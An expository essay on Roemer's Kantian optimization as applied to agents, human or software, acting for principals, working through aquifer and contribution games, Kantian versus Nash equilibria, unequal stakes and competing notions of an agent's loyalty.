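# Kantian optimization and undivided loyalty to one's own principal

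## Agents, principals and two ways of testing a decision

Kantian optimization is a way of making decisions when the result for each party depends on what the others do. A Kantian optimizer takes the action she would like everyone to take, whereas people usually are assumed to choose the action that would serve them best if everyone else carried on as before. The Yale economist John Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, proposed this to explain how people who care only about their own welfare still manage to cooperate, and he proved that it leads to efficient outcomes in a wide class of games. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the command to act only on rules one could will everybody to follow. The connection is loose, because Kant's command binds people whatever others do, while the reasoning that Roemer (2018) describes in *A theory of cooperation in games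 with an application to market socialism* depends on trust that others will reason the same way.

Roemer's players mostly choose for themselves, but people and programs often choose on someone else's behalf, as when a lawyer settles a client's case, a negotiator agrees a price for a company, or a program bids in an auction for its owner. Economists and lawyers call whoever chooses the action the agent, and the person or body whose interests are at stake the principal. The usual worry about agents is that they have interests of their own and will shirk or take bribes. But loyalty is a puzzle even for an agent that wants only what is good for its principal, because an agent that asks what it would like everyone to do will sometimes pass up a gain its principal could have had.

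### Two farms and one aquifer

When farmers draw on the same underground water and each pumps as much as suits her own crop, the water runs low and all of them end up worse off than if they had all pumped less. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, use this standard example to introduce the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between individual and joint interest.

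Suppose two farm owners, A and B, each leave the pumping to an agent, which might be a manager or a piece of software. Each agent can cooperate by keeping to a modest limit or defect by pumping all it can. The agents choose at the same time and cannot make a binding agreement. The table gives the result for the two principals, with A's number first.

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
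|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers stay the same throughout.

A payoff function assigns a player a number for every combination of actions. A's agent uses A's payoffs, which are 5 if that agent alone defects, 3 if both agents cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. The situation is a game because A's payoff depends on what both agents do.

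A best response is the action that gives an agent's own principal the highest payoff, given what the other agents do. If B's agent cooperates, A's agent can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. If B's agent defects, A's agent can get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, so A's agent does not need to guess what B's agent will do. The payoffs are the same for B's agent, so defecting is its best response too.

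A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation isn't one because either agent could raise its principal's payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting while the other cooperates.

Mutual defection is also not Pareto-efficient, meaning that another outcome of the game makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mutual cooperation gives both owners 3, while mutual defection gives them 1. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two lopsided ones. If A has 5 and B has 0, any change that helps B leaves A with less. Efficiency is therefore a fairly weak guarantee for a single principal, since an efficient outcome can leave that principal with nothing.

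The waste comes from an externality, an effect of a choice on someone the chooser does not take into account. When both agents are cooperating and A's agent switches to defection, A gains 2 and B loses 3. When B's agent is already defecting, the same switch means A gains 1 and B loses 4. B loses more than A gains in both cases, but the payoff function of A's agent does not include B's loss.

### The unilateral test and the uniform test

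An agent can test a planned action by imagining a change to it and asking whether its principal would do better. A Nash optimizer tests unilateral deviations, in which it changes its own action and the other agents keep theirs, while a Kantian optimizer tests uniform deviations, in which every agent makes the same change at once.

| | Nash optimizer | Kantian optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Question for A's agent | What does A get if I alone switch? | What does A get if we both switch? |
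| Payoffs it compares | 5 with 3, or 1 with 0 | 3 with 1 |
| Action | Defect | Cooperate |

All the numbers in the second table are A's. Natalie Gold explains in her review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate* (2019) that the Kantian still asks what is best for herself, but considers only outcomes in which everybody behaves alike. This excludes the two cells in which the sides act differently, and with them the chance of gaining at the other side's expense.

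At least with these payoffs, the result also holds when the agents can choose at random between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate independently with the same probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This rises until p = 1, so a Kantian agent wants both sides to cooperate for certain. Roemer worked out the general condition for this, which some payoffs don't meet. If a lone defector received 7 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 5p − 3p², which peaks at p = 5/6. Kantian agents would then each defect one time in six, and each principal would expect slightly more than the 3 that certain cooperation brings. A Kantian agent doesn't value cooperation for its own sake, but cooperates when its own principal does best from everyone's cooperating.

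The uniform test can be calculated without knowing B's payoffs, but A's agent cannot change what B's agent does by imagining that both of them switch. If A's agent cooperates and B's agent defects, A gets 0 where a Nash optimizer would have secured 1. Roemer accepts Nash equilibrium as the rational solution when players meet once with no history between them, and he does not claim that the Kantian question is a rational one to ask there. He thinks the question makes sense only under two conditions. The players must be in the same boat, so that the common action that is best for one is also best for the others, and each must have grounds to trust the others, usually from past experience or custom. He uses the term "conditional Kantians" for people who reason this way only when enough others do, such as a resident who starts to recycle once a certain share of the neighbourhood does.

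### A second game, with contributions of any size

The prisoner's dilemma has two players and an all-or-nothing choice. A good deal of the theory concerns larger groups and actions that come in degrees, so a second example is useful. There are n agents, and each contributes some amount, zero or more, to a common project. Write xᵢ for the contribution of agent i. Its principal receives

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ²/2.

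Each principal benefits from the full total but bears only the cost of its own agent's contribution. That cost grows with the square of the contribution, so a second unit costs more than the first. If three agents contribute 1, 2 and 3, the total is 6 and their principals receive 5.5, 4 and 1.5 after costs, so the principal whose agent contributed least does best. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a two-player game of the same form, with a general cost function in place of the square.

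The externality here is positive because an extra unit from one agent adds one unit to what every other principal receives. Roemer calls a game monotone when each player's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the others do more. The contribution game is monotone because each player's payoff always rises as the others contribute more.

When actions are graded, "the same change" can also mean more than one thing. Starting from contributions of 1, 2 and 3, a uniform deviation could double each contribution (giving 2, 4 and 6), add one unit to each (giving 2, 3 and 4), or move everybody to the same level. It matters which of these the agents have in mind, and the solutions of the game appear with Roemer's theorems.

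### Why a Kantian agent is not an altruist

An agent that keeps to the pumping limit when it could defect looks generous with its principal's money. The natural explanation is that it also cares about the other farm, which would be a serious problem for the principal, who hired it to look after one farm.

Roemer distinguishes what a player in a game prefers from how she optimizes, both of which determine what she does. Behavioural economists usually explain cooperation by adding a taste for fairness, a concern for others, or the warm glow of having done a good deed to the player's preferences, and they still have her choose a best response. Roemer leaves her preferences unchanged and changes how she optimizes. He gives the example of two people who build a house together because neither could build one alone. Each wants a roof over her own head and need not care that the other gets one too.

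In the aquifer example, suppose that A's agent is an altruist who counts B's payoff equally with A's. Against a cooperator, the joint payoff is 6 if this agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. Against a defector, the joint payoff is 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases under the ordinary unilateral test, but it has in effect taken on a second principal. The Kantian agent considers only A's payoff, which is 3 if both sides cooperate and 1 if both defect.

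We can distinguish the two agents by changing B's payoffs and leaving A's as they were. Suppose mutual cooperation brings B a loss of 5 instead of a gain of 3. An altruistic agent that expects B's agent to cooperate would now defect, because the joint total is 5 if it defects and −2 if it cooperates. The Kantian agent still compares A's payoff of 3 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect. But it no longer has its reason to expect B's agent to cooperate, because that agent, applying the same test for B, now prefers that both defect.

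Roemer makes a similar point about people who fish on a common lake. A Kantian who is considering fishing 5% longer asks how she would like it if everybody did the same, and decides against it because the extra fishing would reduce her own catch. She does not consider the harm that her fishing does to the others. Roemer allows that a sense of fairness may lie behind the habit of asking this question, though he thinks a liking for symmetry would explain it just as well.

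Savva and colleagues also discuss a norm close to Kantian reasoning, which they call strategic altruism. In the equilibrium concept they study, due to the mathematician Claude Berge, each player's opponents choose whatever is best for that player. An agent of A who reasoned this way would be working outright for B, because its reason for cooperating would be that B then gets 3 instead of 0. Two such agents cooperate with each other, as two Kantians do, and Savva and colleagues note that the two norms look the same from outside in social dilemmas of this kind. An owner who sees steady cooperation in the pumping records therefore cannot tell whether her agent was comparing her payoffs or had started to serve the neighbour, unless she knows how it reached its decision.

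Gold compares Kantian optimization with team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" and then does her part in whatever best serves the team's objective. She suggests that Kantian optimization might be a special case of team reasoning, limited to plans in which everyone acts alike. The distinction matters for an agent because a team's objective may differ from the principal's, while a Kantian agent considers only its own principal's payoff.

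### Three standards of loyalty

Whether a Kantian agent serves its principal faithfully may depend on what one takes faithful service to be. People use the word "loyal" in at least three ways, and an agent can meet one standard while falling short of another. (The duty of loyalty in agency law is a further matter, with rules of its own.)

Under the same-aim standard, an agent is loyal if it ranks outcomes only by its principal's interest. An estate agent who steers a seller towards a low offer because the buyer has promised the agent more business next year breaks this standard, even if the seller never finds out. An estate agent who sells too cheaply because he misjudged the market still meets it, since he was trying to serve only the seller.

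Under the best-response standard, an agent is loyal if she always takes the action that is best for her principal, given what the others do, whatever her motives. Suppose someone sends a friend to buy a used car, and the friend learns that the seller will accept 4,000. If she pays 4,500, she is disloyal by this standard, however devoted she is. The condition "given what the others do" is important because it means holding the seller's behaviour fixed, as a Nash optimizer does with the other players' behaviour.

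Under the authorization standard, an agent is loyal if it decides in the way that the informed principal has agreed to, or would agree to. For example, a flat owner is abroad when the residents meet about a leaking roof, so she asks a neighbour to speak for her and to commit her share of the cost as long as the others commit theirs. The neighbour does so, although the repair would have gone ahead without her share. He fails the best-response standard because he spent her money without affecting the repair, but he meets the authorization standard because he followed her instructions. His loyalty would be less clear if she had left no instructions and he had merely judged that she would want to pay her part, and even less clear if she had agreed without knowing that some of the other residents were likely to back out.

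## What Roemer proved, and what it promises each principal

Roemer's central result is that, in a large class of games, the outcome is efficient if every agent applies the uniform test. But a principal's agent could still have got her more by changing course alone, and if the principals have unequal stakes, she may end up with less than she would have if the agents had all been Nash optimizers.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

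Let Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) be what principal i receives when the n agents choose actions x₁ to xₙ. Each action is a nonnegative number, such as an amount contributed or a number of hours.

A simple Kantian equilibrium is a common action e* that every agent would pick for everybody. For each i, Vᵢ(e, …, e) is highest at e = e*. In the contribution game, a common contribution of e gives each principal ne − e²/2, which is highest at e = n. Three Kantian agents therefore contribute 3 each, and their principals receive 4.5 each. Three Nash optimizers would contribute only 1 each, because any further unit takes more from an agent's principal than the one unit it returns, and their principals would receive 2.5 each.

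This works because the three principals are in the same position. Suppose instead there are two principals, A and B, and B cares nine times as much about the project. If T is the total contribution and x is the contribution of a principal's own agent, A receives T − x²/2 and B receives 9T − x²/2. If both agents contribute e, A receives 2e − e²/2, which is highest at e = 2, while B receives 18e − e²/2, which is highest at e = 18. The agents disagree about how much everyone should contribute, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium.

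Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, dealt with this by comparing changes instead of actions. The agents may start from unequal contributions, and each asks whether it would prefer that everyone's contribution be multiplied by the same factor. A profile (a list of everyone's actions) is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would prefer any such change. Formally, for each agent i, Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) is highest at r = 1 among all r ≥ 0.

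He later introduced the additive Kantian equilibrium, which the economist Joaquim Silvestre had suggested to him. In this equilibrium, no agent would like everybody to add or subtract the same amount, so Vᵢ(x₁ + r, …, xₙ + r) is highest at r = 0 among all r that leave no action below zero. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2017) illustrates this with a hunter who would like a two-hour nap while the others go on hunting. She takes it only if she would be happy for everyone to nap for two hours.

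### Why the outcome is efficient

Roemer (2018) states that every simple, multiplicative and additive Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto-efficient. In a strictly monotone increasing game, each principal gains whenever another principal's agent does more. Roemer writes out the proof for the simple case and remarks that the multiplicative one is very similar. The idea is that in any supposedly better profile, some agent raises its action by the largest ratio. That agent's principal would do at least as well if every agent matched the increase, but in equilibrium the agent has already rejected such a common increase.

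Let x be a multiplicative equilibrium of an increasing game in which every action is positive. Suppose that another profile y leaves no principal worse off than x and makes at least one better off. Let r be the largest of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, and let k be an agent with that ratio. If every action in x is multiplied by r, agent k's action becomes the same as in y. Every other agent's action is at least as high as in y, because its ratio was no larger than r.

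If at least one of these other actions is strictly higher than in y, principal k does better under the rescaled profile than under y, since its own agent does the same and someone else does more. But y was already at least as good for k as x, so agent k would want everybody to rescale x by r. If none of the other actions is strictly higher, the rescaled profile is y, and an agent whose principal does strictly better in y than in x would want the rescaling. Both cases contradict the assumption that x is an equilibrium, so no such y exists.

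For example, take the equilibrium in which three agents contribute 3 each, and let y be the profile (3, 3, 6). The third agent has the largest ratio of contribution under y to contribution at the equilibrium, which is 2. Its principal receives −6 under y. If all three agents doubled their contributions, that principal would receive 0, which is better than −6 but worse than the 4.5 it receives at the equilibrium.

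In a strictly decreasing game, such as fishing on a common lake, the same argument uses the smallest ratio. For an additive equilibrium of an increasing game, it uses the largest difference yᵢ − xᵢ.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof divides by the equilibrium actions, so it requires them to be positive. If nobody contributes anything, multiplying by any factor leaves everyone at zero, so the profile passes the multiplicative test. Roemer notes in the published version of his 2017 paper that this all-zero profile is an equilibrium but is not efficient. In the contribution game, it is worse for every principal than the Nash outcome. The profile fails the additive test because each agent would like everybody to add something.

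The theorem also fails for games that are not monotone. Roemer's example is the battle of the sexes. A woman prefers dancing and a man prefers boxing, but both would rather go out together than apart. In one version, each person gets 1 if they go together to that person's favourite event and 0.75 if they go together to the other's. Each gets 0.01 if they go separately to their own favourites, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's. The game is not monotone because a higher chance that he chooses boxing helps her only if she is going there too.

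Under the uniform test, both should choose their own favourite with the same probability, about one half, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.44. If they both went to the boxing, she would get 0.75 and he would get 1, but the test can't select this outcome because only one of them gives way. The test's result is still slightly better than the Nash equilibrium in which both randomize in the same way, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.43.

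Efficiency also depends on which outcomes the game allows. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) point out in *Kant-Q* that when agents choose from a short list of actions, a simple equilibrium is efficient only among outcomes that involve no randomizing. The rule for dividing what the agents produce may matter in a similar way. People who fish on a common lake normally keep what they catch, and a multiplicative equilibrium might be efficient under that rule even though another way of sharing the fish would be better for everyone.

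Roemer proves that in the fishing game, if no fisher would prefer that everyone change their hours by the same factor, then no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. When everyone's hours change by the same factor, each fisher's share of the total catch stays the same, and she receives that share of any extra fish. She is content with the current hours when the fish she would require for another hour of work equal what the lake yields from another hour. This is exactly the condition for efficiency, however the catch is divided. For hunters who divide the catch equally, the additive test guarantees efficiency but the multiplicative test does not.

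### What every agent passes up

Suppose now that all the agents are Kantian, that they have reached a positive multiplicative equilibrium of an increasing game, and that the payoff functions are smooth. Since Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) is highest at r = 1, its derivative with respect to r is zero there. Written out, this gives

xᵢ · ∂Vᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · ∂Vᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0.

The term before the sum is what principal i gains or loses when its own agent does proportionally more. The sum is what it gains or loses when all the other agents do. In an increasing game the sum is positive, except at points where all of its derivatives are zero, so the term before it must be negative. Every agent i could therefore raise its principal's payoff by contributing slightly less while the others don't change their contributions. In a decreasing game the signs are reversed, and each agent could raise its principal's payoff by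 contributing slightly more. The same argument without the factors xᵢ and xⱼ shows that the additive test has the same consequence at a positive equilibrium.

When three agents contribute 3 each, any one of them could cut its contribution to 1 and raise its principal's payoff from 4.5 to 6.5. By the best-response standard, all three are disloyal, although none has been cheated and the outcome is efficient.

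All three are loyal by the same-aim standard, because the equation contains only effects on principal i. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) contrasts this with John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing who they will be, and so must imagine themselves in other people's positions.

Using a different version of the uniform test would not remove the conflict with the best-response standard. Roemer notes that when payoffs are differentiable, any interior Nash equilibrium of a monotone game is inefficient, where "interior" means that no action is at the edge of its permitted range. So at any efficient interior outcome, however the agents reached it, at least one of them is not playing a best response. If every principal insists on the best-response standard and the agents cannot make binding agreements, the principals give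 up efficiency.

The principals may still think that relaxing the standard is a good exchange. In the equal-stakes game, each principal gives up the chance of 6.5 and receives 4.5 instead of the Nash payoff of 2.5. More generally, Roemer observes that in a symmetric game the simple equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium in which everyone acts alike, unless the two coincide. This is because the simple equilibrium is by definition the best outcome in which everyone acts alike. The argument does not apply when the principals differ.

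### Unequal stakes

Principals A and B again have stakes of 1 and 9. The numbers in this example are calculated directly from the definitions and don't appear in any of the papers.

A Nash optimizer contributes until the cost of another unit equals its principal's stake, so the agents contribute 1 and 9. At a multiplicative equilibrium, the square of each agent's contribution equals its principal's stake times the total contribution. B's agent therefore contributes three times as much as A's, and the only positive solution is 4 and 12. At an additive equilibrium, each agent considers both agents contributing one more unit, which would bring its principal twice the stake, so they contribute 2 and 18.

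| | Contributions of A and B | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 1 and 9 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| **Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium** | 4 and 12 | 8 | 72 |
| **Additive Kantian equilibrium** | 2 and 18 | 18 | 18 |

Both Kantian outcomes are efficient, but each leaves one principal worse off than the Nash outcome. Under the multiplicative test, A's agent contributes four times its Nash amount while B's agent raises its contribution by only a third, and A loses 1.5. Under the additive test, B's agent doubles its contribution from 9 to 18, and B loses 31.5.

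B's payoff of 18 is less than the 40.5 that B's agent could secure by contributing 9, even if A's agent contributed nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in a certain class of symmetric monotone games, the simple equilibrium always gives each player more than the others could hold her down to, but their guarantee does not extend to principals as unequal as these two. B's agent could also raise B's payoff from 18 to 58.5 by cutting its contribution back from 18 to 9 alone. At the multiplicative equilibrium, each agent could gain only 4.5 by changing its contribution alone.

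Altruistic agents, which maximize the sum of both payoffs, would have treated A much worse. Each would contribute 10, leaving A with −30 and B with 130. Roemer shows that in a symmetric game, agents who maximize everyone's total can also arrive at the simple Kantian equilibrium, so a principal can't tell from the outcome which kind of agent it has, though it can when the stakes are unequal.

"Efficient in the game" does not take side payments into account. The multiplicative equilibrium yields a total of only 80, compared with the altruists' 100. If the payoffs were in money and B could pay A, both agents could contribute 10 and B could pay A 40, leaving A with 10 and B with 90. Both would prefer this to the 8 and 72 they get in the equilibrium. An agent that can negotiate such a payment may therefore serve its principal better than one that only applies the uniform test.

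Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, find the same difficulty when two people differ in income. Each divides her income between a public good, which both enjoy, and private consumption. Her utility is the logarithm of the total public good plus the logarithm of her own consumption. At the multiplicative equilibrium, both contribute half of their income. The richer person always prefers this to the Nash outcome, but the poorer person prefers it only if the other's income is less than 1.25 times her own. Sloev and Lianos assume that nobody will defect, so inequality alone gives the poorer person a reason to refuse. If the inequality is only just above the threshold, the richer person can remove that reason by first transferring some income to the poorer one, and still be better off than at the Nash outcome.

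Sloev and Lianos also apply the multiplicative test to consumption instead of contributions. Since people consume whatever they don't contribute, this describes the same choices, but it changes the equilibria. There are now infinitely many, all efficient, including one in which both people consume the same amount. The poorer person prefers that equilibrium to giving half of her income, while the richer person prefers giving half of hers. They add that the richer person would still choose equal consumption over the Nash outcome, but their formulas support this only if her income is less than about 2.4 times the poorer person's.

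### Universalizing the gains

A Kantian equilibrium can leave someone worse off than Nash play would. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, considers this an important limitation because he takes mutual benefit to be the essence of cooperation. His example has the same structure as the income model of Sloev and Lianos. The two players have incomes of 1 and 3, and each player's payoff is the public good multiplied by their own consumption. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer player contributes nothing and gets a payoff of 1.5, while the richer player contributes 1.5 and gets 2.25. In the multiplicative equilibrium, the poorer player's payoff falls to 1 and the richer player's rises to 3.

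Grillo proposes defining "the same behaviour" by its results. Actions count as alike if together they give every player an equal gain over the Nash outcome. Each player then chooses the action that would be best for her if the others acted so that everyone's gain equalled hers. She still maximizes only her own payoff, but among these outcomes her payoff rises only when everyone else's does, so all the players choose the same outcome. In his example, the two players contribute 0.1875 and 1.8125, and each gets 0.125 more than her Nash payoff. He proves that every player does better than at the Nash equilibrium, unless the result is that equilibrium, and that the result is efficient under fairly mild conditions on the set of possible payoffs.

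Under Grillo's rule, A contributes about 2.8 and B about 14.0. A receives about 12.9 and B about 52.9, so each gains roughly 3.4. For a principal who worries about losing from a Kantian bargain, the rule improves on both of Roemer's tests.

Grillo acknowledges that the rule requires comparing gains across people. Changing the units of B's payoff would therefore change which gains count as equal, even though B's preferences stayed the same. An alternative is to fix an efficient target that everyone prefers to the Nash outcome, and to treat actions as alike when they bring all the players the same fraction of the way there. This avoids comparisons between people, but the players must first agree on the target. Grillo's rule also requires agents to know more. A's agent can apply Roemer's tests knowing only A's payoffs, but to apply Grillo's rule it must also know B's, which B's agent may have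 reasons to keep private or misstate. The rule also fails the best-response standard, since A's agent contributes about 2.8 when its best response is 1.

### Where the scale begins

Another reply keeps the multiplicative test but changes the zero from which the agents measure their actions. Roemer had already described a continuum of tests between the multiplicative and the additive one. The agents add a fixed number β to every action, multiply by the common factor and then subtract β. With β = 0 this is the multiplicative test, and as β grows it approaches the additive one. In effect, β moves the zero by the same distance for every agent.

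Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, let each player have a different minimum action. The common factor scales only the part of a player's action above that minimum. They prove that any efficient outcome with positive actions is a multiplicative equilibrium for some choice of minimums, if the payoff functions are concave and everyone's actions affect the others in the same direction.

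The proof is easiest to picture with two players, on a graph whose axes are their actions. Each player's indifference curves connect the combinations of actions that she finds equally good. At an efficient point with positive actions, the two players' curves touch and so share a tangent line. Multiplying both actions by a common factor moves the players along the line from the origin. A small move along the tangent makes neither player better or worse off, so an efficient point passes the multiplicative test when the tangent goes through the origin. If the tangent misses the origin, one can move the origin to a point on the tangent.

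For A and B, it is enough to change B's starting point. The table shows the results, again calculated directly, when A's contributions count from zero and B's count from four different minimums.

| B's contributions count from | Contributions of A and B | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4 and 12 | 8 | 72 |
| **7.5** | 3 and 13.5 | 12 | 57.4 |
| **16** | 2 and 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **26.25** | 1.5 and 27 | 27.4 | −108 |

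Counting from 7.5 gives both principals more than the 9.5 and 49.5 they get in the Nash outcome. Counting from 16 reproduces the additive equilibrium, and counting from 26.25 ruins B. All four outcomes are efficient, and in each one, both agents apply the multiplicative test only to their own principal's payoff.

Sloev and Lianos welcome this flexibility because it lets a society settle fairness separately and still get an efficient outcome. They leave open how people would agree on the minimums. (Sloev and Lianos show in their paper on reference points that the starting point also matters when a Kantian meets a Nash optimizer.) Custom may not settle the matter either, since Roemer considers the simple test natural but not the multiplicative and additive tests, which he offers as recommendations. An agent that wants only what is best for A therefore has good reason to argue for one scale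 before it agrees to apply the test, and B's agent has as much reason to argue for another.

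## What the principal loses when others defect

In the aquifer game, a Kantian agent gets A 3 instead of 5 if B's agent cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 if B's agent defects. A loses more relative to a best response when B's agent cooperates, but only defection leaves her with less than the 1 she would have got if both agents were Nash optimizers. This happens whenever B's agent is a Nash optimizer, even an honest one.

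### One Kantian and one Nash optimizer

The size of the loss depends on which uniform test the agent uses. In the contribution game with two agents, principal i receives x₁ + x₂ − xᵢ²/2. Two Nash optimizers contribute 1 each, which gives each principal 1.5. Two Kantians contribute 2 each, which gives each principal 2.

Now suppose that a multiplicative Kantian contributes x and faces a Nash optimizer, which contributes 1 whatever the other does. If both contributions were multiplied by r, the Kantian's principal would receive

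r(x + 1) − r²x²/2.

The Kantian is content with x if this is highest at r = 1. Setting the derivative to zero there gives

x² = x + 1,

and the positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. The Kantian's principal then receives about 1.31 and the other principal about 2.12. Sloev and Lianos prove that the order is the same for any smooth cost that rises ever more steeply. The Kantian's principal gets less than two Nash optimizers would have got her, and the other principal gets more.

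The Kantian contributes less than 2 because the other side contributes so little. Doubling everyone's contribution would bring in only one more unit from the Nash optimizer, compared with two from a fellow Kantian. An agent that uses the simple or the additive test contributes 2 whomever it faces.

| Test the agent uses | Its principal's payoff against a Nash optimizer | Its principal's payoff against an agent of its own kind |
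|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral (Nash)** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Multiplicative** | 1.31 | 2 |
| **Simple or additive** | 1 | 2 |

The principal can lose much more in other games. In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) consider two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. A multiplicative Kantian runs one firm and a Nash optimizer runs the other. To put numbers on their example, suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the total output of both. Two Nash optimizers would each produce 4 and earn 16, while two Kantians would each produce 3 and earn 18.

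When a Kantian firm competes with a Nash optimizer, the Kantian firm earns nothing. It evaluates changes in output with its market share held fixed, so it prefers a total output of 6, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. But if it produces any positive amount y, the Nash optimizer's best response is 6 − y/2, which brings the total to 6 + y/2, and the Kantian firm would then prefer that both produce less. Both firms are satisfied only when the Kantian firm produces nothing and its rival earns the whole monopoly profit of 36.

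Firms that compete on price lose less. In Sloev and Lianos's example, each firm sells 10 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Two Nash optimizers charge 6.67 and earn 44.4 each. A Kantian facing a Nash optimizer charges 8.57 and earns 42.9, a loss of under 4%. The loss is small because the rival's best response to a higher price is to raise its own.

Long (2016), in *The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes*, explains that Kantians who do worse than their neighbours keep acting as Kantians because utility is not the only thing that counts for them. That may be a good answer for a person with a conscience, but it isn't available to an agent whose payoff function is only its principal's interest. Such an agent has to change either the way it decides or the situations in which it decides that way.

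### Cooperating only in company

Roemer believes that many people are conditional Kantians and that few apply the uniform test regardless of what others do. A conditional Kantian agent that expects B's agent to defect will defect too, so A gets 1 instead of 0.

Usually the agent won't be sure whether B's agent will cooperate. Suppose it puts the chance at q. Cooperating then brings A an average of 3q, and defecting brings her 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so it is the best response whatever the value of q, and its advantage grows as q rises. If the agent cooperates only when q is at least 1/3, A can still expect at least the 1 that mutual defection would have given her. This condition removes the smaller loss relative to a best response, the 1 point A loses when her agent cooperates with a defector, but not the 2 points she loses when it cooperates with a cooperator.

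Roemer gives each person a threshold, the share of others she must see acting as Kantians before she will do so herself. Suppose that a hundred farms share the aquifer and that every agent's threshold is one half. If 60 agents are keeping to the limit, the other 40 will join them, but if only 40 are, those 40 will stop. So universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable. A district that begins with everyone defecting will stay that way, even though every agent would cooperate if half the others did.

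Roemer calls people with a threshold of zero saints. They cooperate before anyone else does, and he thinks virtually every successful case of Kantian cooperation has involved some of them. But ten saints among the hundred agents change nothing if the other ninety are waiting for half the group to cooperate. If instead ten agents wait for 10%, another ten for 20%, and so on up to 90%, everyone ends up cooperating, because each group that joins raises the total enough to bring in the next.

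If ten agents act as saints, cooperating whatever others do, and too few others join them, their ten owners keep paying for a movement that never forms. A person who chooses to be a saint pays for it herself, but an agent that acts like one spends its principal's money. An agent may also find it hard to learn whether others will cooperate. Roemer's recyclers build trust by watching their neighbours, but agents that meet once and choose at the same moment can't see what the others do before choosing.

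An agent that cannot tell whom it faces might cooperate first and punish defection afterwards. Roemer sketches a population in which people meet in random pairs, and Kantians always cooperate but penalize anyone who defects against them. The penalty exactly cancels the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and Roemer concludes that the Nash optimizers would then cooperate too.

His calculation, however, has all the Nash optimizers choose one common probability of cooperating, which is a uniform test. A Nash optimizer that tested its own action alone would be indifferent when facing a Kantian, and would still gain by defecting against another Nash optimizer. With the aquifer payoffs and equal numbers of the two kinds, raising the penalty above 4 makes cooperation the best response whatever the other Nash optimizers do. But punishing B lowers A's own payoff, and in a game played once, A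 gets nothing back from it after B's agent has defected. An agent that carries out the threat therefore departs from a best response again.

### Moving the zero

A different remedy is to change the zero point from which the Kantian measures contributions. In their paper on reference points, Sloev and Lianos set it at the level a Nash optimizer would choose, which is 1 in the contribution game.

On this scale a Nash optimizer contributes zero, so its contribution stays at zero whatever factor the Kantian imagines. The uniform test therefore becomes a unilateral one, in which the Kantian asks what it should contribute if the other agent's contribution doesn't change. The answer is 1, and both principals get 1.5.

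Two Kantians can still reach the efficient outcome. If each contributes 1 + z and both multiply z by r, each principal receives 2(1 + rz) − (1 + rz)²/2. At r = 1, the derivative with respect to r is z(1 − z), which is zero when z = 1. Both agents then contribute 2, and each principal gets 2. But the derivative is also zero when z = 0, so the pair can remain at the Nash level, where each principal gets 1.5. Sloev and Lianos assume that two Kantians will settle on the better equilibrium.

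Suppose the agents in the aquifer game rescale their probabilities of cooperating. A defector's probability is already zero and stays zero under any factor, so a multiplicative Kantian that faces a defector will also defect, and A gets 1. Two multiplicative Kantians can still cooperate for certain and get 3 each. Against a defector, A gets 0 only if her agent uses the simple test, under which it picks one action for everybody.

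This repair works only if the agent knows the Nash level. That is easy in the contribution game, where a Nash optimizer with the same stake always contributes 1. In general, the level depends on the other principal's stake and costs, which her agent may keep private. A Kantian that wrongly estimated the level at 0.5 would contribute 1.5 against a Nash optimizer, and its principal would get 1.375, so a rough estimate gives only part of the protection.

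If the agents choose at the same time, the agent must also predict whether the other will contribute 1 or 2. Sloev and Lianos stress that their Kantian, unlike a conditional Kantian, never switches to another way of optimizing, but it still needs this prediction. If it mistakes a Nash optimizer for a Kantian and contributes 2, its principal gets 1, the same as without the repair. When Sloev and Lianos calculate how well Kantians do in a mixed population, they assume that each agent can see which kind it is facing.

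Sloev and Lianos's *Moral Geometry* goes further and lets the Kantian choose the whole scale. The Kantian announces an increasing scale before the firms act and cannot change it later, and both firms' actions are measured on it. Multiplying both actions by a common factor on this scale can then mean a large change in the Kantian's own action and a small change in its rival's. If the rival's imagined change is tiny, the Kantian's test is close to a test for a best response. In the market where firms choose quantities, the Kantian can then earn almost the 16 it would get as a Nash optimizer.

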